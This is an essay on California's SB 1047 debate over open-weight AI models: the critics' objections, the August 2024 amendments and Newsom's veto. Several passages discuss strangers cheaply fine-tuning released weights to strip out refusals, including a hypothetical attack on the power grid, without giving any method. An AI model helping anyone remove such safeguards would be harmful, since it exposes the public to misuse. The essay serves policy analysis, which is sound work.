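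Mowshowitz expected enforcement to be too weak. He pointed out in the spring that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill and good faith was a defence. Complying might even protect a developer from liability by showing that it had done what the law required. He valued the bill mainly because it would make companies publish their safety plans and test results, so outsiders could object before anything went wrong. By his account, Stephen Casper, who later worked on the filtering experiments, also saw basic transparency as the bill's main mechanism and thought it a bad sign that the industry fought so hard against it.

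Gao was reasonably confident that courts would treat open-weight developers fairly. He gave the example of a developer that tests an open model thoroughly and finds it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. A few years later, someone invents better software that lets models plan and use tools, and a terrorist uses it with the same weights to make such a weapon. Gao thought the developer would not be liable, because it could not reasonably have anticipated the invention.

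Gao was probably right about a true breakthrough. But developers already know that supporting software tends to improve, even if they can't say how, so a court might have asked whether the developer had left any margin for ordinary progress. Gao also thought a model had to make a large difference before its developer was responsible. He thought halving the cost of an attack would probably not count, but cutting it a hundredfold probably would. He considered the standard of reasonable care too weak to prevent the worst outcomes from AI, so he thought people who opposed the bill because of that standard were overreacting.

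Buterin was less sure how courts would read those words. The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California's AI Safety Bill* (2024), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, paraphrases his position without quoting him. It reports that he had worried earlier versions of the bill might restrict open-source models, but was generally supportive by late August. He still wondered whether the duty of reasonable care might be interpreted to restrict open weights, especially since some people wanted to ban them. The article does not identify the amendments that changed his mind, so it is only modest evidence that rewriting the bill won over people who cared about open release.

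He had good reason for his remaining doubt, since reasonable care could well have meant keeping a very capable model's weights private. Gao accepted that outcome, and Greenblatt accepted it with some hesitation. The outcome might have surprised someone who supported the bill mainly for its testing requirements.

Lessig and Bengio trusted companies much less than they trusted the law. Lessig pointed out that whistleblowers had accused some companies of ignoring their own safety procedures, and he valued the bill's audits and protection for employees. Bengio wrote that companies should not be allowed to "grade their own homework", although he also praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk. The yearly audits ease this tension for a company that keeps its weights private, because it can still act on what the auditor finds. An audit can do little about a model whose weights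 are already public, though it can help the company improve its next release.

### The employees' letter

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter supporting it. Counts of the signatories range from at least 113 to more than 120. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among their employers. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had left Google; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people; and Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

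The signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. OpenAI opposed the bill, so its employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with the company.

The letter is good evidence that some people who built the most advanced models supported SB 1047. But the signatories were a small, self-selected group from companies with thousands of employees, and people who disagreed had no similar letter to sign. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the sponsors' count of more than 70 academic researchers who also backed the bill.

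Neither statement that Axios quotes mentions open weights. A person could have signed because they wanted open-weight models restricted, because they trusted the amendments to protect those models, or because they cared about whistleblowers and had no view on release. Agreeing that reasonable safeguards are feasible also leaves open the hardest question for an open-weight developer, which is what to do when no safeguard will survive fine-tuning. Gao addressed that question in the explanation he posted the day the letter appeared, but there is no way to tell how many other signatories would have given the same answer.

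## Open-model researchers who shared safety aims and objected

The employees who signed that letter could support SB 1047 without taking a position on open-weight models, but organizations that publish or host such models had to take one. On 8 August 2024, a month before the employees wrote, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener in a joint letter that they supported the bill's goals but expected it, as written, to harm open-source AI. Mozilla makes the Firefox web browser. EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group whose founders came together in 2020 because they thought OpenAI was holding back research by keeping its GPT-3 model private. They then trained and published similar models.

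The three organizations thanked Wiener's staff for consulting them and praised CalCompute, the bill's plan for public computing resources that researchers could use. They asked for large amendments but did not ask legislators to reject the bill. Mozilla went further after the bill passed, asking Newsom in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) to pursue alternatives.

### What the joint letter asked for

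In early August the bill still required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The organizations called the bill's definition of "reasonable assurance" open-ended and wanted legislators to work out a clearer one with open-source developers, academics and businesses.

Earlier arguments about the phrase "reasonable assurance" support their complaint. In the spring, Jessica Taylor, a critic of the bill, thought no developer could give such an assurance in good faith, because nobody knew how to stop users from talking a model out of its refusals. She thought legislators would do better to drop the bill or ban the training of covered models outright. Mowshowitz replied in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) that auditors use the term to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. He believed he could already give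 that assurance for every model then publicly available. Later in August, legislators changed the wording to "reasonable care", which is no more precise but which courts have long interpreted.

The organizations also worried about who would decide which models the bill covered. From 2027, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division could have changed the compute threshold. The organizations wanted the law to require the office to update the threshold regularly, after consulting the people affected, and to relax it if larger models proved harmless. They predicted that startups and universities would otherwise soon be training covered models.

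That prediction overlooked the $100 million condition, which only the Legislature could change, as California Assembly staff had pointed out. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement that EleutherAI's own executive director, Stella Biderman, wrote for a Senate forum in 2023, said that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion weights or more. The largest Llama 3 model has twenty times that many weights and was still not a covered model. Falling computing prices would also have loosened the rule without any action by officials. The request for consultation had more merit, and the final bill partly met it. By Mowshowitz's account, a nine-member board replaced the division, and at least one member had to come from open source.

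The letter's complaint about the bill's definition of open source had less to do with developers' duties. Many companies publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, and the organizations thought the definition left such models out. They suggested working with the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. That was an odd choice, because the initiative's definition does not allow restrictions on use. By August none of a developer's duties depended on whether its model was open source, so a wider definition would not have made releasing weights easier.

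The organizations' most important request was that legislators reconsider the requirement covering derivatives. Developers had to identify tests and test results that would be enough to show that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the organizations thought a developer acting in good faith might find this impossible. They did not propose a replacement. They wrote that responsibility should be divided among parties according to what each could feasibly do and how it affected users. That approach works when a business adapts a model and sells the result, because the business can run its own tests, but it does not help when an attacker adapts the model.

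Other critics had raised more specific problems with the derivative clause in the spring. Charles Foster described a case in which developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and developer C cheaply combines the two. Under the wording at the time, A might have been held responsible for the combination despite having done nothing wrong. Mowshowitz replied that B's model would itself be a covered model, and that A would not be held responsible under his proposal to compare each model with safe ones.

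Quintin Pope calculated that a popular open-weight model could exceed the bill's $500 million damage line without making any crime worse. The FBI had reported about $12.5 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2023. If 5 percent of cybercriminals used the best open-weight model of the day, that model would play a part in $625 million of damage a year. Mowshowitz answered that ordinary fraud was not one of the harms the bill listed. He was right about the text, though he also suggested clearer wording. Pope's figures still show that a fixed amount of damage is an awkward measure for a general tool, because the amount of harm involving the tool in some way grows as more people use it.

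John Pressman concluded that limits of this kind mostly restrict how widely people can use a technology. He proposed that courts weigh the extra benefit of releasing a model's weights against the extra harm. Mowshowitz was open to this if the developer made the comparison before release, since a regulator that decided afterwards could not take the weights back.

### The word processor and the ransom note

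Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face defended their request about derivatives by comparing open models to word processors. They wrote that the developer of a word processor cannot reasonably assure anyone that no criminal will use it to draft a ransom note. They thought it equally unreasonable to expect developers of open models to control what users do. Howard (2024) had made nearly the same comparison in April in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, likening a model to a word processor, calculator or web browser. Howard predicted that only big businesses with large legal teams would make such tools if their makers were liable for every use.

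The comparison leaves out how much the tool contributes to the crime. A kidnapper without a word processor can use a pen. SB 1047 took this into account from the start. Under the spring version, a capability counted as hazardous only if the disaster would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A word processor would not have met that definition, and neither would a model that only corrected the kidnapper's spelling. The worry behind the bill was a model that, unlike a word processor, supplies expertise the attacker lacks, for example by working out why a batch of nerve agent keeps failing. The amount of harm matters too, because the law generally expects more care from people whose mistakes could kill thousands.

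The comparison fits hacking better, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Moonshot could remove little of the danger from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but O'Brien and colleagues had more success reducing biological danger in small models.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee compared AI models to trucks instead. In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written in July, he pointed out that someone can turn a truck into a bomb with fertilizer and diesel fuel, but that it would be crazy to ban trucks for that reason because they do far more good than harm. This is a better comparison than the ransom note, because a truck bomb can cause mass casualties and the truck is hard to replace with something else. Lee expected that a model that helped hackers but helped defenders more might likewise do more good than harm, and he was unsure whether SB 1047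 would let a developer argue this in court. A developer probably could have, since judges often consider an activity's benefits when deciding whether its risks are unreasonable. But Lee also thought a careful company lawyer would advise against relying on that argument.

Nick Moran compared the derivative clause to a ban on selling blank books. In Moran's view, if a developer teaches its model no chemistry and a stranger then fine-tunes it on manuals for chemical weapons, the stranger has written the dangerous part. Mowshowitz disagreed because writing is the hard part of making a book, whereas a cheap fine-tuning run relies on abilities that the original developer paid for. He would have asked whether the altered model helped the stranger much more than the manuals alone. That test is sensible, and a developer can try it before release by doing the fine-tuning itself.

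The organizations also objected that controlling users would violate the users' privacy. This objection was weaker against SB 1047, because the bill did not require developers to monitor people who had downloaded their models.

### Howard's proposal to regulate deployment

Howard went beyond asking for amendments and proposed a different kind of law, which would regulate deployment (running a system that uses a model) but not the release of weights. To explain why, he printed the first ten weights of a Llama 3 model, numbers such as 0.0005 and −0.0016, and noted that the code that runs them is under 300 lines long. The code multiplies lists of numbers and produces another list, which has no effect on the world until somebody connects it to something such as a chat window, an email account or a control system. Howard concluded that releasing weights does no direct harm and that the law should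 apply when someone makes that connection.

Howard thought a deployed system was also easier to regulate. Its operator can test it in the form people will use, filter its inputs and outputs, have staff check its decisions, and let people appeal them. Many harmful uses are already crimes, with or without AI. A law on deployment could also cover small models, which SB 1047 did not. His example was Robodebt, an automated welfare scheme in Australia that treated thousands of people unfairly.

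Howard believed SB 1047 needed only a small edit to work this way. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that works out how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. He argued that a base model, which has only learned to predict missing words, does not fit this definition, so the bill might not apply to almost any large model. He wanted to keep the definition but change the word "model" to "system". Two days later, Howard (2024) reported in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* that the Assembly privacy committee had told him the wording came from another bill, AB 2885, whose drafters had combined existing definitions, all of them for systems.

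That explains the awkward wording, but it does not show that the bill missed base models. The definition required only that a model's output "can" have influence, and a base model's output can influence a great deal once somebody uses it. A court would also have hesitated to rule that a bill about models trained with 10^26 FLOP did not apply to base models.

The larger problem with Howard's proposal is that anyone can deploy a released model, including people no regulator can reach, such as someone abroad who runs it on private machines without California knowing. On 17 June Howard wrote that leaving the release of models unregulated would not reduce safety, but on 19 June he acknowledged that a law regulating systems "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm". It would stop only well-meaning people from causing harm by accident.

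This concession matters a great deal for the disasters SB 1047 addressed, because people who attack a city with a biological weapon or shut down its power grid do so on purpose. Howard's law would have worked best against a model that causes a disaster while acting on its own, because a company might let that happen through carelessness. Mowshowitz had rejected Howard's April version of the idea, writing that a focus on usage "does not work. Period." He argued that once a dangerous ability is on the internet, the state can only punish people after they use it or watch everyone all the time. Punishment afterwards is how the law handles most crime, and it may be good enough for fraud, but it would do little to deter someone who plans to kill thousands and does not expect to face a court.

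Howard wrote that legislators had to choose between concentrating control in large technology companies, by effectively banning the release of large models, and giving more people access, including more people with bad intentions. He complained that no politician or sponsor of the bill had openly faced this choice. Some of its other supporters had, including Greenblatt, who had already described the bill as a ban on releasing models with hazardous capabilities and explained why he thought that was reasonable.

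Howard presents a starker choice than necessary because he assumes that nobody can ever reasonably guarantee a model's safety before someone builds it into a system. That is true if "guarantee" means certainty, but the bill did not require certainty. A developer can attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later. Such tests cannot rule out every future use, but they can distinguish a model that gives a novice no real help from one that does. A legislator can then allow the release of only the first.

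Some open-weight developers now accept that they should make this judgment before release. Thinking Machines, which had just published two open-weight models, wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that open models carry "real misuse risks" and that release is irreversible. The company tests a model, considers whether defenders are ready for it, and chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports.

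Howard also warned that if California restricted release, developers would leave the state and Americans would come to depend on Chinese models. The second prediction has largely come true even though Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, lists four key open-weight releases for the first eight months of 2026, all of them Chinese. Any California law on release would be hard to enforce against companies in Beijing or Hangzhou.

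### Lambert on the incentive to release

Nathan Lambert, who gave that lecture, is an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. His July 2024 article *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* discussed two common criticisms of the bill. One was that small developers could not afford to comply. He thought the other was more important, that organizations would become "even more wary of releasing their weights" if a company that published a large model were in some way liable for what later derivatives did.

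This argument holds however courts would have applied the bill. A company that serves a model earns money from its users and can treat legal risk as a cost of doing business, but one that gives the weights away earns nothing directly from most of the people who use them. It may benefit indirectly. Lee quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had saved billions of dollars because other companies standardized on the hardware designs it had published. But such benefits are hard to put a figure on, while a lawyer can easily describe a lawsuit, so even a small legal risk might persuade a company to keep its weights private. The startups and university researchers who would lose most from that decision would have no say in it.

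Lee came to a similar conclusion after a week of interviews with both sides. He thought the clause on derivatives could "keep Meta's lawyers up at night", because Meta could not stop strangers from removing its models' refusals, and withholding the weights might be the only sure way to comply. When he raised this with Mowshowitz, Mowshowitz replied that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

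Mowshowitz's reply is convincing for a model that fails its tests, but it does not cover a company that finds nothing alarming in its tests and still keeps the weights private because its lawyers are nervous. Lambert's argument is strongest in that case. The bill became less reassuring to such a company in June, when the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. Nobody can say how often companies would have withheld weights for this reason, because the bill never took effect. Only a few companies could have afforded to train a covered model and give it away, so the caution of one or two legal departments could have made a large difference.

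Lambert also thought that regulating models put open developers at a disadvantage. People who work with open weights exchange only models, while a product like ChatGPT combines a central model with many others. Lambert expected its maker to define "the model" in whatever way suited it. He wanted developers to be responsible only for known harms "native to the model", with separate rules for whoever deployed a system. His proposal doesn't settle who is responsible for a dangerous ability that is present in the weights but appears only after a cheap fine-tune. SB 1047's supporters would have called such an ability native to the model.

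He suggested regulation that included rules on AI-generated sexual images of real people, ways to mark content as human-made, and a right to have personal data removed. He also wanted public investment to give researchers access to the most advanced models. One reader asked how most of this could work with open weights, since nobody can enforce such rules on a person running a private copy. The same question applies to Howard's proposal.

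### How the objectors saw the risk

All of these critics said they wanted AI to be safe, or at least did not object to that aim. It is much harder to find one who also said that AI might cause disasters on the scale SB 1047 addressed and opposed the bill because of how it would affect open release.

Biderman comes closest. In her Senate statement, she called AI safety "a real and pressing issue" and argued that keeping a model private only hides its dangers, because users can easily get around the filters on commercial products. She did not mention mass casualties or extinction, and she was writing before SB 1047 existed. She later went further on a podcast in August 2026. Buteau's *Lessons from Stella Biderman* quotes her as saying there that if the goal is to make the world as safe as possible, people should not be developing frontier models at all, "just full stop". She also said on the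 podcast that she saw no reason to think wide access to AI would help hackers more than defenders in the long run.

A person can therefore fear advanced AI and still favour openness. Her argument about hacking is serious, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. It is weaker in the short run, when much old software remains unpatched, and it does not easily extend to biological weapons. But neither statement concerns SB 1047. The joint letter is the nearest thing to her position on the bill, and organizations, not individuals, signed it. EleutherAI researchers, including Biderman, later took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so the group did work on making open weights safer.

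Most of the others took no position on catastrophic risk when they criticized the bill. Howard had called its intent commendable in April, but in June he declined to say whether its aims were appropriate. He ended by asking how likely it was that an open-source superintelligence would save humanity from extinction. He also wrote that AI could become the greatest source of power in history, but the danger he described was that a few companies would control it. Lambert wrote that Hinton, Bengio and Hendrycks reasoned well about some things but had "blind spots" if SB 1047 was their answer to what to regulate now. He was judging the bill's timing and design more than the danger. Foster, Pope and Pressman argued about how the clauses worked, which didn't require any particular view of the risk.

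The other two organizations behind the joint letter were also noncommittal. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune that the aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's earlier positions. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports his objection that the bill's drafters had pictured only large companies, when public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train models. Mozilla came closer to doubting the bill's premise. Introducing the letter on its blog, Mozilla (2024) called the harms the bill addressed critical but "as of now theoretical", though it also said it shared the goal of reducing AI's risks.

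Other opponents doubted the danger more openly. The machine learning pioneer Andrew Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) and called for work on "AI's real risks" instead. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill's focus on "hypothetical existential risks" in an August letter to Wiener, which the committee's Democrats published. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The *Open Letter* in which signatories asked Newsom for a veto in September has 228 entries, including a few duplicates, mostly from founders, investors and engineers. One signatory dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomsayers". Another, the Berkeley computer scientist Joseph Gonzalez, wrote that researchers need open models for work on AI safety, but he did not say which dangers he had in mind.

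Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the bill premature in June, although his company was known for its concern about catastrophic risk. According to Goldman, he wanted the industry to agree on its own safety policies first, an objection unrelated to open weights.

Very few people who accepted the risk of catastrophe publicly opposed SB 1047 for the sake of open release. Those who accepted the risk and also valued open weights, such as Greenblatt and Buterin, mostly supported the bill with reservations. Some researchers may have objected on these grounds but kept quiet, particularly if they did not want to side with investors who thought the danger was imaginary. Lee gave a simpler explanation in July, which is that people who think catastrophe is likely will not want the most capable models to be freely available, while those who think it remote will see little reason to give up the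 benefits of releasing them. He reported that Hendrycks, whose group sponsored the bill, put the chance that powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence at 80 percent.

Some of the objectors' arguments depend more than others on their view of the risk. Foster's example of the combined models and the complaint that nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" meant are equally strong if catastrophe is likely. Howard's proposal is weaker in that case, because it would let deliberate attackers use whatever developers chose to release. Someone who takes that threat seriously could accept the proposal only if they believed it would be even more dangerous for a few companies to have sole control of the best models.

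## The August 2024 amendments, the reactions and the veto

On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with amendments that met many of the critics' complaints. Several of the amendments followed a letter of 23 July in which Anthropic (2024) told the committee's chair that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made a long list of changes. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible if a catastrophe happened rather than prescribe how to prevent one. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

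Anthropic thought a developer should share liability if a flaw in its safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else partly caused it. It wrote that courts rightly do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. A developer, however, can train a model to refuse destructive tasks. This argument fits open-weight models less well, because other people can cheaply train the refusals away. In that respect a company that publishes weights resembles the laptop manufacturer, though it can still decide not to publish them.

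### What the amendments changed

The best-known change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which shifted the test from a developer's confidence in a result to its conduct. Calvin explained that the new standard allowed for the fact that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. This especially helped companies that publish weights, since they know least about how people will use their models.

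The bill's final text still prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and this important clause did not mention care. Under a literal reading, a company that tested its model thoroughly but misjudged the risk would have broken the law by releasing it. A cautious lawyer would have noticed the omission, but a court would probably have considered the company's care anyway, because the bill listed factors for judging the care required under that whole section.

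The amendments also limited the largest civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had objected that the state could sue for large sums when nobody had been hurt. A company that serves its own model may still have time to fix a problem once the threat is imminent, but with an open-weight model it may by then be too late to do anything about the copies. The Attorney General might have argued that publishing a model able to help build a biological weapon was itself an imminent threat, since nobody could withdraw it. The bill did not define the term, so it is hard to know whether this argument would have succeeded.

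The amendments removed courts' explicit power to order a model shut down or deleted, although courts could still order other appropriate relief. Anthropic had called deletion extreme because it could destroy something that took enormous time and money to make, and suggested letting a company keep a few copies under very tight security. Neither a shutdown order nor a deletion order would have affected other people's copies of an open-weight model.

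The committee removed the Frontier Model Division, the planned state regulator, and gave its three main jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would update the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, expanded from five members to nine, would have to approve all three.

Finally, Wiener moved CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, to the University of California. Calvin presented this as help for open-source and academic researchers who could not afford large-scale computing. But under the final text, a consortium would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to place the cluster in the university. Mowshowitz explained that legislators could not legally order the university to take it. Even the planning would begin only if a state budget paid for it.

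### When a stranger's attack would count

The amendments also clarified that a developer was responsible only for harm it had caused or "materially enabled". Under the final text, a developer could do either through its "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model, so a company could not defend itself by saying it had only published the weights.

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model and then publishes it. A stranger spends $50,000 fine-tuning it to remove its refusals and improve its hacking, then uses it to attack the electricity grid. The attack does $600 million of damage, which is enough to count as a critical harm. The fine-tuning cost is far below the $10 million at which responsibility could pass to the stranger.

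In one version of the story, the stranger had already tried for months with published hacking tools and smaller models, and had failed. The altered model then found an unknown flaw and wrote a working attack. The stranger succeeded only with the company's model, so its release materially enabled the harm. A court would still have to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. The company would have a good defence if it had fine-tuned the model in a similar way before release and found that it could not discover such flaws, but probably a weak one if it had tested only the original. The penalty for a first violation could reach $20 million, and the state could also seek damages.

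In another version, security researchers had already posted code for the same attack, and the stranger used the model to tidy it up but could have caused the same blackout without it. The company would then owe nothing under the bill for the attack, even if it had tested the model carelessly. The Attorney General could still ask a court to make the company test properly.

Many real attacks would fall between these two. The stranger might have managed with other tools, but only after another year of work. Mowshowitz read the amended bill in a way that was generous to developers, writing that there "cannot have been alternative means" if a developer was to be liable. The text did not go that far, since a model can make a material contribution to an attack that was already possible. The bill also gave no figure for how much time or money the model had to save.

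The amendments also limited the exclusion for public information to what an ordinary person could reasonably get, which made it harder to use as a defence. Calvin said harm would still count if, for example, a model did an expert's work by combining obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had criticized the bill from the start, doubted that courts could apply the causation rule well. In a late-August podcast debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, he asked how often investigators know exactly which tools a hacker used, let alone what the hacker typed into a model. He feared that an ambitious prosecutor would bring a case on incomplete facts and that one judge's poor decision would then set the standard for the country.

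Ball's worry is more serious for open-weight models, because a company that serves a model may have records of what the attacker asked, while someone running a private copy can delete them. But the state would have had to prove its case, and without those records it could not have shown in many attacks that a particular model was involved.

### Which objections remained

| Objection | August change | Was it answered? |
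|---|---|---|
| Nobody can give "reasonable assurance" about a new model | "Reasonable care" | Mostly, though the ban on risky releases did not mention care |
| Developers could be blamed for harm their model barely affected | Developer must have caused or materially enabled the harm | Mostly, though "materially" was left to the courts |
| The state could seek large penalties before anyone was hurt | Harm or an imminent threat required | Mostly, though courts could still issue orders earlier |
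| A court could order a company to delete its model | Shutdown and deletion no longer named | Partly |
| A new regulator would have vague and growing powers | Frontier Model Division removed | Partly, since another agency took over its main jobs |
| Researchers lack computing power | CalCompute moved to the University of California | Only if the state paid for it |
| Developers cannot control what strangers do to released weights | No change to the duty to take care over derivatives | No |
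| Large but harmless models carry the full set of duties | None | No |

The last two objections mattered most to anyone publishing weights. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked legislators to reconsider the duty concerning derivative models. The amendments softened the standard but kept the duty. Legislators also did not restore the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, which they had removed in June.

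Ball found further problems in the amended text. He pointed out in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that a developer would have to send the Attorney General a yearly assessment of how its safety plan might fail. He thought an open-weight developer would in effect have to say that its model was less secure than a closed one, and that others would use this against it. That might well have happened, but if strangers can remove a model's safeguards, the state has good reason to want to know. Developers of closed models would also have had to discuss their own weaknesses.

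He also complained that the bill did not address safeguards that make a model worse at its job. This is a fair practical concern, but reasonable care normally involves weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents. A court would be unlikely to require a safeguard that ruined a model to reduce a tiny risk.

Ball also worried about the rules for auditors. On the podcast, he imagined the state requiring them to examine how customers used a model. An open-weight developer has no such records for downloaded copies, so it could not pass the audit. He admitted that he had not worked this out in detail. The bill offered some protection against a badly written regulation, but did not rule one out. Auditors were to check compliance with duties that did not include monitoring users, and the agency had to consider the views of the open-source community, which had a seat on the board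 that approved the rules.

### Who changed their position

Anthropic (2024) changed its position the most. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, it described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but said it was not certain. It welcomed the requirement that companies adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, as well as the clearer responsibility for downstream harm. It warned that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

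Anthropic still disliked several provisions. It thought the Attorney General could overreach by seeking court orders before any harm had occurred, and it found it unclear how the agency's guidance related to the mandatory audits. It had also asked for 15 days to report a safety incident, but the bill still allowed only 72 hours. None of its remaining complaints concerned open weights. Its change of mind is therefore good evidence that a large developer of closed models could tolerate the bill, but little help in judging whether an open-weight developer could.

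Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 in 2025, when it endorsed Wiener's next AI bill and complained of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." This is in tension with its August 2024 letter, which had praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety plans to the companies.

Mozilla, by contrast, became more critical of the bill. In the joint letter it had only asked for changes, but after the Legislature passed the bill, it thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" and asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives". Its one specific complaint, also made in the letter, was that officials would not have to update the compute thresholds as AI proved safe.

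That was a weak reason to reject the final text, which required the agency to update the thresholds every year and aim them at models posing a significant risk. The duty concerning derivatives would have been a stronger reason. After the veto, Roll Call reported that Mozilla thought the bill would have shut out "players building on open source", including academics and nonprofits. The bill could have hurt these groups only indirectly, through the caution that Lambert expected from companies like Meta.

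The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with Hugging Face among its founding members, wrote that its concerns from May "remain", including undue burdens on open-source development, and it favoured a veto. It did not discuss any of the amendments. In a letter of 19 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), some members of Congress did acknowledge that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw substantial problems in the bill's structure.

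Ball softened his tone but still opposed the amended bill. He had thought Anthropic's July letter sensible and had hoped for a compromise. On the podcast he called the new version "quite significantly improved" and better than some other AI bills then before the Legislature. But he also listed criticisms that had hardly changed since February, including that the bill was a "purgatory" for open models. He believed its liability rules would make publishing the most capable future models difficult, if not impossible.

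Ball also said he would change his mind if AI became so dangerous that releasing a model without extensive testing was wildly irresponsible. In that case, he wrote, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with the danger, but he did not see enough evidence that this was about to happen. He and the bill's supporters had come fairly close on how a law might work, and they disagreed mainly about whether the danger was near enough to justify one.

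### The last debate before the votes

On the podcast, Ball spoke with Calvin and Steve Newman, who was starting a project to make public arguments about AI more constructive. Ball expected Meta to be legally responsible for the vast majority of modified versions of its next large Llama model. Calvin answered that Meta would have to show it had taken reasonable care, but would not have to guarantee those versions or pay for every harm they did. Both descriptions were broadly right.

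Ball suggested that Meta might write a licence excluding California, as he thought it planned to do for the European Union. Calvin pointed out that Meta has its headquarters in California and would have to move to escape the bill. Ball immediately agreed that he had been wrong. A licence would also have done little to keep the weights out of California, since anyone can copy them across a state line.

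Wiener had presented the bill as narrower than the liability developers already faced under existing law. Ball replied that people seldom win negligence cases against software makers, even though cyberattacks on faulty software cost billions of dollars a year. He thought this relative freedom from liability had helped the software industry succeed. He said courts might treat AI models the same way, and that SB 1047 would remove that possibility.

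Calvin agreed that such cases were difficult, but thought developers relied too much on the disclaimers in their licences. A bank hacked by someone using a model, for example, would never have signed the licence. He also compared an AI catastrophe to the opioid crisis, after which courts accepted claims against the drug maker Purdue Pharma that had once looked novel. The comparison suggests that developers would have less protection after a major disaster than they think, though it doesn't suggest they would have none.

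All three liked the idea of safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Newman said progress on them would be the best result he could hope for from the bill. Ball thought such a method would make reasonable care easy to define, because a developer could apply it and then hold responsible anyone who spent a lot of money undoing it. But he noticed that the method Tamirisa and colleagues had published that month seemed to make models slightly worse. Other researchers later defeated that method.

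The debaters also disagreed about whether to wait before regulating. Ball expected Congress to act quickly once a model did something frightening. Calvin, like Mowshowitz, feared that a law written in a crisis would be harsher, and he expected a few national security officials to write it with no time for outsiders to correct it. Newman doubted that governments learn in time, citing how little they had done to prepare for the next pandemic. Ball accepted that waiting carried this risk. He also criticized people on his own side who wanted to publish even AI that matched human abilities in every area and let the systems fight each other. "That can't possibly be the plan," he said. He predicted that the Legislature would pass the bill and Newsom would veto it.

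### Newsom's reasons

While Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, he told an audience on 17 September that he worried about its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Fortune, 2024). His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), issued twelve days later, did not mention open source or open weights. It also did not discuss the shutdown requirement, modified copies or the developer's liability for them.

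Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. Covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

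Addressing these two complaints would affect open-weight developers in opposite ways. A law based on how people used AI would place most duties on whoever ran the system, much as Howard had proposed, and a company could publish weights with little legal risk. But a law covering small models that might be dangerous would apply to universities and startups that SB 1047 did not cover. Many of them publish their weights, and few could afford yearly audits. Newsom did not say which approach he preferred.

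Like Howard's proposal, a law based on use could not stop deliberate attackers. Newsom's complaint about basic functions was stronger, because a large model used only for harmless office work would still have needed a safety plan and an audit. The exemption that legislators removed in June might have addressed it.

Newsom still supported regulation when he vetoed the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. He accepted that the state might need to act without Congress, provided it relied on evidence. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that the bill had mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Wiener complained in a statement that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. He warned that the most powerful AI companies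 now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

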